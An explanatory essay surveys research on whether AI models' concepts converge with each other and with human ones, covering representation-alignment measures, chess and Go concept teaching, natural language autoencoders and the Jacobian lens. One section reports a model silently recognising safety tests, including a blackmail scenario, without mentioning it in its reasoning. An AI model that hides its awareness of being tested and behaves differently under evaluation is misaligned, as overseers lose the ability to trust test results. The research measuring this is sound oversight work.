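People can put a model's vectors into words only to the extent that its concepts resemble ones they already have. Researchers disagree about whether that resemblance will increase or decrease as models improve.

### Two predictions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when they learn different tasks from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a model that predicts either well has to represent something about that world.

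Many representations are enough to tell cats from dogs, but far fewer would also help a model judge distances, read road signs and recognise faces. Models that learn more tasks therefore have fewer ways to differ. Huh and colleagues add that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and that networks tend to learn simple solutions.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a conjecture by Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, about how interpretability changes as models get stronger. He thought very simple models are easy to interpret, and somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on muddled versions. Better models then develop clearer concepts. For example, Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected this improvement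 to continue until models reached about human ability, and then to reverse as they moved to concepts that were "still crisp but now quite alien".

Olah commented under Hubinger's post that this was a pretty accurate description of his views. He hoped that people would still be able to learn the alien concepts, though with more and more effort. Hubinger suspected that the decline would affect unaided readers but that people working with AI tools might avoid it. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. According to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he thinks AI systems' concepts "just keep getting more alien" as the systems become more powerful.

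Huh and colleagues predicted how models compare with one another, while Olah predicted how models compare with people, so evidence for one prediction doesn't necessarily count against the other.

### Measuring whether two models represent things alike

Researchers compare two models by checking which inputs each one represents as similar. They can't compare activations number by number, because one model may have 4,096 activations per layer and another 1,024, and even models of the same size may use their activations differently.

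Huh and colleagues used a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, they listed the k other inputs whose vectors were closest in one model, made the same list for the other model, and counted the overlap:

score = average over all inputs of (neighbours on both lists / k)

Suppose k is 3 and the input is a photograph of a lighthouse. In one model, its nearest neighbours are another lighthouse, a harbour and a windmill. In the other, a church tower replaces the windmill. The lists share two of three neighbours, so this photograph scores 0.67.

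The researchers first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more closely than the weak ones did. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They checked whether pictures that the vision model treated as similar had captions that the language model also treated as similar. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models.

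The match was still far from complete. The top score was only 0.16, meaning that lists of ten neighbours shared 1.6 on average. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) on 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or reflects major differences. Part of the gap probably comes from the captions, since more detailed captions raised the score.

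They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Some training methods teach a model to make two things similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance would predict:

similarity of a and b = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

For example, if rain appears in 5 percent of scenes and umbrellas in 2 percent, they would appear together in 0.1 percent by chance. If they appear together in 1 percent, the ratio is 10. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, and either identifies the event, the ratio is the same for pictures and text, so a model trained on either would learn the same similarities.

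Real pictures and captions don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture the sight of a total solar eclipse. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but calls the Platonic explanation unmotivated. It argues that the statistical structure of reality isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

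### Why much of the convergence disappeared

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity measures give larger models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated, which weakens the evidence for convergence.

The problem is worst for global measures, which compare the similarities among all the inputs at once. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is one of the most popular. If two models produced only independent random numbers, some of their activations would still correlate by chance, and CKA adds up these chance correlations. The usual version of CKA would give such models a score of about 0.5 if each had as many activations as there were inputs, and about 0.9 if each had eight times as many, the highest ratio in the study.

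Greater depth can also raise similarity scores by chance. Researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Models with 32 and 24 layers have 768 pairs between them, and the highest of 768 chance scores is likely to exceed the highest of 50. Since stronger models tend to be both wider and deeper, their scores could rise without any real convergence.

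Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and took the score that only 5 percent of the shuffled results exceeded as the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold count as zero. If a pair of models scores 0.6 on CKA and the threshold is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. The threshold for shared neighbours is much lower, because chance agreement depends on the length of the neighbour lists and not on the width of the models. If the score is 0.16 and the threshold is 0.02, the calibrated score is 0.14.

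The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for another global measure from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85, so stronger language models did match vision models more closely on which inputs were close together. However, the distances between those inputs didn't match, since a version of CKA that concentrates on short distances showed no alignment after calibration.

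The models agree on which things are neighbors but disagree on distances, both between neighbors and between things further apart. Gröger and colleagues call their version the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student, because it concerns relations between things rather than a single ideal picture.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. The researchers point out that the neighbour measure ignores distances while the global measures depend on them, so the comparison changes both the scale of the structure and whether distances count. To separate these effects, they joined all 1,024 inputs for each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, which takes 1,023 links, and counted the links that two models shared. All 204 pairs of models shared more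 links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more.

This challenge is weaker than it looks, because the shortest network always links each input to its nearest neighbour, which makes at least half of its links local by construction. That may be why the new scores followed the neighbour scores so closely, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. do confirm the point about distances. They gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models, with a 10 percent difference cutting the weight to about 0.39. Only 35 to 39 percent of the original score remained. Some loss was inevitable, but the score also rose less with model size as they made this requirement stricter.

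Shuffling also can't show why two models have the same neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that part of the reported alignment may reflect spurious correlations instead of a shared reality. Shuffling removes coincidences but leaves patterns that come from how people collect data. For example, people usually photograph sheep on grass and mention both in the caption, so a vision model and a language model could each place sheep close to grass even if neither has learned what sheep eat. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among models that predict how an environment will change, which rely less on captions. It also finds that a model's architecture limits this convergence.

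### Whether better vision models are easier to read

None of these measurements involves people, but the rising half of Olah's curve implies a prediction about human readers that researchers can test. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested it with nine image classifiers and more than 1,900 participants. The participants saw nine images that strongly activated one unit of a network and nine that activated it least. They then had to say which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time. This task tests the predictive half of understanding.

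Participants gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units, and were right about 80 percent of the time when the examples were real photographs. They did no better with larger models, or with models trained on 400 million images instead of 1 million. The classifiers' own accuracy ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, but the units of the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. Participants did slightly worse with the newest designs than with the oldest, GoogLeNet, which is another name for Olah's example InceptionV1. When the researchers chose new images that activated the unit less extremely, participants' accuracy dropped sharply for all the models.

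They also ranked the models by how closely their decisions resembled people's, and again found no link with readability. A model can therefore classify images much as people do without having units that are easier to understand.

The study doesn't refute Olah's conjecture, because he was writing about concepts and the participants judged single units. A large model may spread one clear concept over many units, each of which looks confusing on its own. The study also didn't repeat his comparison, because AlexNet wasn't among the nine models. But it does show that readability doesn't automatically improve with accuracy, at least for the units that researchers find easiest to examine.

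### How models and people sort everyday things

Language models allow a more direct comparison with human concepts, because psychologists have collected careful data on how people sort words. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used three classic 1970s studies covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They took the vectors for these items from more than 40 language models, grouped nearby vectors with a standard algorithm, and compared the groups with the human categories. The models scored about 0.55 in their best layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

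The models matched human judgments much less well within a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's vectors reflected this, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. The test covers only one simple way of representing typicality, so a model may still represent it in another form.

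Model size made surprisingly little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 for its match with human categories, as high as or higher than models a hundred times larger. Shani and colleagues also tracked one model, OLMo-7B, through its training. Its match with human categories improved quickly at first and then slowly, with no sign of its categories moving away from human ones.

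Shani and colleagues conclude that models and people organise concepts for different purposes. They score any way of grouping items by adding two costs:

total cost = complexity + distortion

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. With eight items in two groups of four, naming the group supplies one of the three bits needed to identify an item. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. Dividing the items into more, smaller groups raises complexity and lowers distortion. The models' groups scored lower than the human categories on complexity and distortion combined. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards compression at the expense of nuance. They suggest that people keep less compact categories because these help with flexible reasoning.

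However, this comparison favours the models, because the grouping algorithm looks for groups with low distortion among the model's own vectors, while people formed their categories without reference to those vectors. The models' groups are therefore almost guaranteed to score better on this measure, and their doing so is little evidence about what human concepts are for. The evidence on typicality doesn't have this problem and is the better reason to think the finer structure differs.

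Models' concepts of colour do seem to move towards human ones. Huh and colleagues describe research showing that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, and that larger models match human perception more closely.

Huh and colleagues also cite research that links a vision model's performance to its similarity to the brain's visual system, though other work they cite finds that training data plays a large role. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the hypothesis to predict that larger and more competent models should match brain recordings more closely, if brains share the representation that models are approaching. Even a close match would not make a model readable, because people can't read the activity of a brain either. Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post a year later, observed that people easily understand human concepts but neuroscientists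 struggle to recover them from neurons.

### Human chess concepts inside a chess model

In chess, models have passed the human level at which Olah expected the reversal. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studies a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level, with a rating of about 2,750. It chooses moves without searching through continuations, so any information it uses about a position has to be in its activations.

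The researchers looked for six concepts that chess players use, including control of the centre and the knight outpost, a square from which enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away. They took positions that experts had labelled with these concepts and trained probes to tell from the activations whether a position had a given label. Guessing would again be right half the time. They tested four of the model's 18 layers:

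| Layers | Typical accuracy of the better probes |
|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 70–85% |
| 15 | 50–65% |

Accuracy at layer 10 generally fell in between. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that early layers represent chess as people do and later layers drift towards alien representations.

They also tested the probes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, making memorised openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. For the most accurate type of probe, the drop ranged from 4 points for control of the centre to 11 for knight outposts. The researchers take this as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns. Alternatively, the model may just represent these positions poorly, since it plays Chess960 at close to amateur level.

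Accuracy does decline in the deeper layers, but this could happen because the model drops information it has already used, without an alien concept replacing the human one. Someone who adds 17 and 25 and keeps only the total can't recover the two numbers from 42. Similarly, the last layers have to produce a probability for a move, and by then the model may no longer need to represent the knight outpost that made the move attractive.

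The information may also be in activations that the probes didn't read. Two of the three types read only the activations for the token that stands for the chosen move, although the model processes 79 tokens for each position. The third type read the activations for all 79, and its accuracy fell too, but it was a poor detector even on ordinary chess, scoring 57 to 67 percent. A concept could also remain in a form that simple probes can't detect.

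Reading the move token may have made the early layers look more human than they are. One of the six concepts is the advance of a pawn on the left side of the board. A probe could often recognise this from the move alone, so its success would not show that the model represents a strategic idea.

Above all, the study compares layers of a single model. The model uses all 18 layers to choose each move, so layer 2 is not a weaker player than layer 15. Testing Olah's conjecture requires comparing weaker and stronger models. It also requires evidence of what the stronger models represent, because failing to find six human concepts doesn't identify any concept that people lack. Lomasov and colleagues did not look for new concepts in the deeper layers, but other researchers have extracted some from the chess program AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

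### Models can agree on something people lack

Two AI models could converge because both had found a real and useful distinction for which people have no concept. The neighbour score would rise just as it would if both had learned a concept people already have, such as that of a lighthouse. Similarly, bees and many birds can see ultraviolet light, and some flowers that look plain yellow to people have ultraviolet markings. If a bee and a bird grouped a hundred such flowers in almost the same way, their agreement would be excellent evidence that the markings exist, but it would not help a person see them.

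Huh and colleagues could therefore be right, and so could Olah. Models might become more like people while they learn what people know, then continue to become more like one another as they move away from human concepts. Huh and colleagues note that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Today's models may be converging partly because their developers share that aim and train them on data that came from people.

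The studies support a modest overlap between models' concepts and human ones. As models improve, their measures of which things are alike become increasingly similar to each other. Language models' everyday categories also have roughly the same boundaries as people's, but their distances between concepts and degrees of typicality match people's poorly. The studies provide much less evidence about what happens beyond human ability. The language models in the convergence studies come from older families such as BLOOM and LLaMA, and Shani and colleagues couldn't include models such as GPT-5 because their developers don't publish the necessary vectors. The chess model is the only one that plays near the top human level, and the study didn't compare it with weaker or stronger versions to show which way its concepts were moving.

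## Experiments in teaching people machine concepts

If models have concepts that people lack, researchers can test whether people can learn them by extracting a few and trying to teach them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did this with four of the world's best chess players.

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays far better than any person. Its neural network picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses those moves to explore how the game might continue. Lomasov and colleagues tested a chess model for six concepts that people already had, while Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people might not have.

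The study defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that another player can learn and then use on problems it hasn't seen. This includes new ways of combining familiar ideas, so a concept could count as new without being machine-only in the strict sense.

### How the researchers found candidates

The researchers started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61 percent against the weaker. Their disagreement suggests that the right move depends on something AlphaZero learned late in its training.

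For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had considered. They looked for a vector v that separated the two. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations at the same step of the better and the worse line, then at every step

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For example, if z⁺ is (2, 5, 1) and z⁻ is (2, 3, 4), the vector (0, 1, 0) gives a score of 5 for the better line and 3 for the worse one. Many other vectors would work, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. This sets most entries to zero and drops activations that don't matter. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

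They searched two late layers in which the activations from AlphaZero's games covered more independent directions than those from human games. They counted the directions by running 17,184 positions from each source through the network. AlphaZero's games covered about 5 percent more directions in one layer (8,269 against 7,857) and 3 percent more in the other. A direction is not necessarily a concept, so the difference only suggested where to look.

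### Which candidates survived

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers first removed any vectors that they couldn't teach to another network. For each vector, they collected positions, called prototypes, in which AlphaZero's preferred line fitted the vector. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained the student on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

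Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. Students trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played such positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 more rounds of its original training.

The second filter tested whether a concept was new to people. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from a limited number of the main directions in human games, and then from the same number of directions in AlphaZero's games:

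novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave a smaller error than human games, no matter how many directions they used. Passing this test shows that the concept fits AlphaZero's play better than human play, but not that people lack it. A grandmaster might know an idea well but seldom have a chance to use it.

The teaching filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 percent of those left. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 passed both filters.

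The teaching filter makes the results hard to generalise. It removed some candidates that were useless or too specific, but it would also have removed any that were too complicated to learn from a small set of examples, which are the concepts people are most likely to struggle with. The student had the same design as its teacher and had already gone through part of the same training, so if it couldn't learn a concept from examples, a person probably couldn't either. The experiment with grandmasters therefore tested whether people can learn some of AlphaZero's more teachable concepts.

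### What the grandmasters learned

The four players were all current or former world champions of some kind, and ranked in the top 0.004 percent of internationally rated players. Each studied three or four concepts, mostly different from the other players' concepts, in three phases:

- In the first, they tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each concept.
- In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and the play it expected to follow.
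- In the third, they tried four new puzzles for each concept.

The researchers never named or described a concept, so the players had to work out from the examples what the puzzles had in common. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the phases lasted two hours, one hour and two hours. The researchers marked a correct move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong.

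| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

The published table gives the last player's final score as 7 out of 15, but the percentages reported for that player match 7 out of 16. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it.

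In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently pointless detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players usually consider a bad trade, and still stand better. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

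The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, and this player's comments showed an understanding of why the detour worked. AlphaZero's way of combining such ideas seemed new. Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. Their graph linking it to concepts that people had labelled, such as control of space, hints at its meaning but doesn't define it. The player could therefore apply the concept in some new cases, but it was only partly understood, because nobody could say exactly what it stood for.

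### How much the scores prove

Four players are too few to show how well grandmasters in general would do, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If each of the ten changes were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, chance alone would produce eight or more rises in about one of every 18 studies.

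The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight increases and two decreases with this average imply a standard error of at least 0.32. With an error of 0.32, the best case, the average gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero, but the evidence is weaker than reported. One player also accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles solved, and a player who starts with a score of zero can't get worse.

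The study also had no control group. In her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) acknowledges that the researchers never tested the players on a concept they hadn't been taught. The players might have just learned to look for strange, computer-like moves. Schut doubts that this mattered much, since top players work with chess programs all the time, and she adds that such a habit would be useful anyway. But it wouldn't show that people can acquire a particular machine concept. The researchers could have shown some players random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student networks, and compared the gains.

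Other problems could have hidden real learning. The puzzles varied in difficulty. In the last phase, the players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. Schut suggests they had learned the idea but trusted their usual strategies more.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Evidence from professional Go players covers far more people and a longer period. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen, and they measured the move's quality by the difference. For example, if the player's move leaves a 52 percent chance of winning and the program's move leaves 55 percent, the player has lost three percentage points. They counted a move as novel if nobody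 had played it in the same situation in earlier recorded games.

Players chose better moves and played novel moves more often after superhuman programs appeared. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of how AI has changed the play of elite chess players, notes that in Go novelty was also associated with higher quality in this period. It also summarises research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of Go players' moves was fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

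The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement, but something else could have changed in those years. Korean players doing military service serve as a control group, because they had no access to such a program. They didn't improve significantly, while players outside the army did. The AlphaZero study had no such control group.

It is harder to tell whether the players understood the moves they were playing. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people's moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, and suggests that players copy its solutions and pass them on. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Shin and colleagues argue that players don't just copy blindly, and that the programs improve human reasoning and encourage innovation.

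Neither measure can show whether players understand the moves or have only memorised them. Move quality is scored by a program, so a player who memorises a similar program's choices will score well without understanding them. A memorised move can also count as novel if the player found it with a program at home and nobody had played it in a recorded game. Better play late in a game would be stronger evidence of understanding, because those positions rarely repeat and a player can't have memorised the answer. Players' responses when an opponent departs from the program's expected line would also help, since someone who had only memorised that line wouldn't know how to continue.

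Even if players understood the new moves, they had unusually good conditions for learning. Professionals study full time, and they can use a program to check within seconds how good any move is. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a still rare case where machine discoveries shape how people solve problems.

### Training a new word into a model

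Chess and Go players can learn from positions without any explanation in words. Hewitt and colleagues have tested their proposal to create new words for machine concepts in language models. They add a word with its own vector to the model's vocabulary, then adjust only that vector until instructions containing the word produce the kind of answer they want. In a first trial, one new word controlled the length of a model's answers and another made them more varied.

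In later experiments, the researchers asked the model what its new words meant. For example, it said that a word they had trained on incorrect answers meant incomplete or incoherent answers. The model could have made up such an explanation, so the researchers tested it by replacing the word in an instruction with the explanation. If the model then behaved as it did with the word itself, the explanation had captured at least part of the word's effect.

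Some explanations passed this check even though they contained words that seemed unrelated to the concept. The researchers call these words machine-only synonyms. Passing the check therefore shows that an explanation works on the model, but not that a person could learn anything from it. The researchers also chose most of the concepts themselves, such as flattery and short answers, so people already understood them. The experiments show that a trained word can carry a concept into a model and that the model can sometimes describe it, but they don't show that people can learn a concept they lack.

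### Learning through conversation

Good teachers adjust their explanations to what each student finds difficult, which a fixed set of chess puzzles can't do. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to teach this way. Over a long conversation, the model would track what a person knows and misunderstands, and offer explanations without waiting for the right question. For example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, then design puzzles for that weakness and answer questions about them.

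This is a proposal with hypothetical examples, but Kim and colleagues suggest a clear test of whether the teaching has worked. The learner predicts whether the model's concept applies to a new case, and the researchers compare that prediction with what the model does. For example, someone taught through conversation that a model prefers flowery answers would read new answers and predict which ones the model will rate highly.

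A test of whether people have learned a model's concept needs cases where the model and most people disagree. If they agree about 95 of every 100 answers, someone who learned nothing could score 95 percent by relying on their own taste. Only the other five answers show whether the person has learned how the model's idea of a good answer differs from a human one. The AlphaZero study had a related gap, because every puzzle in its last phase was an example of a concept the player had studied. The players never had to recognise when a concept did not apply.

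Sometimes researchers can't check directly whether a concept applies. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring success at a task instead, such as a rise in a chess player's rating. This test is less specific, since a player could improve for many other reasons.

They also point out that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, much as fluent speakers of a language may be unable to explain its grammar. A model could therefore unintentionally teach a mistaken account of its own concept, and the prediction test would help expose the mistake. They consider the approach less suitable for detecting deception, because it depends on a cooperative model.

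Because human trials are slow and expensive, one proposal is to use language models in place of human learners while developing a teaching method. That would save time, but as with AlphaZero's student networks, a lesson that works on another model may not work on a person.

### Whether people could keep up

The grandmasters spent about five hours on three or four concepts and afterwards solved fewer than half of the new puzzles. At three concepts every five hours, one player would need about 170 hours to learn 100 concepts, or roughly a month of full-time work. The players were among the best in the world, and the researchers had already removed nearly all the candidate concepts. Less experienced people, or people learning harder concepts, would probably need longer.

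A group could share out the concepts, though someone would still have to combine any that a single decision depended on.

AlphaZero also stayed the same while the grandmasters studied it. A system that keeps changing might replace some of its concepts before people have learned them. Go players took nearly two years to learn what they could from the new programs, but the programs improved much faster. In 2017 a version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in all three games of their match. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that a few months later this version lost to its successor, AlphaGo Zero, by 89 games to 11.

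Some of what people learn from one program may still apply to a stronger successor. If the successor keeps most of the earlier program's concepts, people only need to learn the new ones. Researchers could measure how much carries over by teaching players concepts from one version and testing whether those concepts still help them predict the next version's moves.

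## Using AI to translate and audit internal states

In the five hours that each grandmaster spent on AlphaZero's concepts, a language model that writes 100 tokens per second could produce 3,600 descriptions of another model's activations, each 500 tokens long. People could study only these descriptions instead of the activations themselves. But nobody has a set of correct descriptions to train such a model on, which is the problem that the story of the vault and the diamond illustrates.

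### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a reader without correct reports. An autoencoder is a pair of programs, one of which turns data into a code while the other rebuilds the data from the code. In the version that these Anthropic researchers built, the code is English text:

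1. The target model processes some text, and the researchers record its activations at one layer for one token.
2. A copy of the target model, the verbalizer, receives these numbers in place of a word and writes four or five short passages about them.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the recorded one, reads the passages and tries to rebuild the numbers.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer.

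Nobody has to know what the activations mean, because the researchers can always compare the rebuilt numbers with the originals. They measure success as

score = 1 − E / E₀

E is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activations. E₀ is the same average for a reconstructor that outputs the mean activation regardless of the text. If E₀ is 10 and E is 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

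This score does not require the text to be readable English, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a given text. This stage brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. In the second stage, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the first.

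One test used the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 followed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text. They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

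The method also helped explain a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

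Each autoencoder covers a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. Using one to describe every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens of text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to translate in full.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A safety test is less informative if the model detects that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in ordinary use. Anthropic used the new method to check for this in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one scenario, the model is given information that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, the verbalizer's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

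Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often a model recognized that it was being tested across 16 evaluations. They translated the activations at 50 random points in each response into text descriptions, and another model judged whether each description showed recognition of a test. They counted a response if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. By this measure, the model recognized the test in more than 5 percent of responses in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten it never mentioned this. Only in the blackmail evaluation did it mention being tested in more than 5 percent of responses.

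The threshold of 5 percent is low for a measure that checks descriptions at 50 points in each response. If one description in 1,000 were a false alarm, about 5 percent of responses would be flagged by mistake. As a control, the researchers applied the method to 50 ordinary coding conversations, and it flagged two, both about designing evaluations. That is reassuring, though exam questions might cause more false alarms. The measure can also miss real cases. On the blackmail evaluation, it found less recognition than the model stated openly, apparently because 50 points cover so little of a long response.

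The researchers also tried to change the model's measured recognition that it was being tested. Shifting its activations in the direction associated with being tested raised this measure, and shifting them in the opposite direction lowered it. Rewriting the questions to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they used, although several differences were within the noise.

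In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. A representation of artificial wording or of a benchmark's usual format would also differ between the two. To find out whether the state affects the model's behavior, researchers need to remove it and see what the model does. Anthropic has done this with a second method.

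### Finding the words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations with a calculation instead of a trained verbalizer. A small change to the activations at one layer spreads through the later layers and makes the model slightly more likely to produce some words, immediately or later in the text. The researchers measure these effects and average them over 1,000 texts, which removes the effects peculiar to any one text. This gives a table of numbers J for each layer. Apart from some rescaling, the score of each word is then

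scores = W × J × h

where h stands for the activations and W for the model's own final conversion into tokens. The logit lens, which researchers used to read CODI's vectors, is the same calculation without J. The new tool, the Jacobian lens, also works in earlier layers, where the logit lens returns mostly nonsense.

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in activation space. J-space is the set of activation patterns that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The researchers find the J-space content of an activation pattern by looking for the few directions that best reproduce it.

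J-space often contains intermediate results that the model never writes. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and the model answers 8. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent with Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out the steps, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list at successively later layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model.

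### What lies outside J-space

About 25 J-space directions are active at a time in the middle layers, and together they account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations. A small signal can still have a large effect, so this percentage doesn't measure J-space's share of the model's thinking. For a typical concept, 6 or 7 percent of the variation lay in J-space. Replacing that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for replacing the rest.

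The rest of the activity supports much of what a model does. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage while the researchers exchanged the directions for "Spanish" and "French":

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
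| Say whether a French sentence has been inserted | yes | yes |

The model must also have represented the language somewhere else, because it kept writing Spanish. Similarly, it could break lines at the right width without a number in J-space, but the number appeared there when the researchers asked how long a line was.

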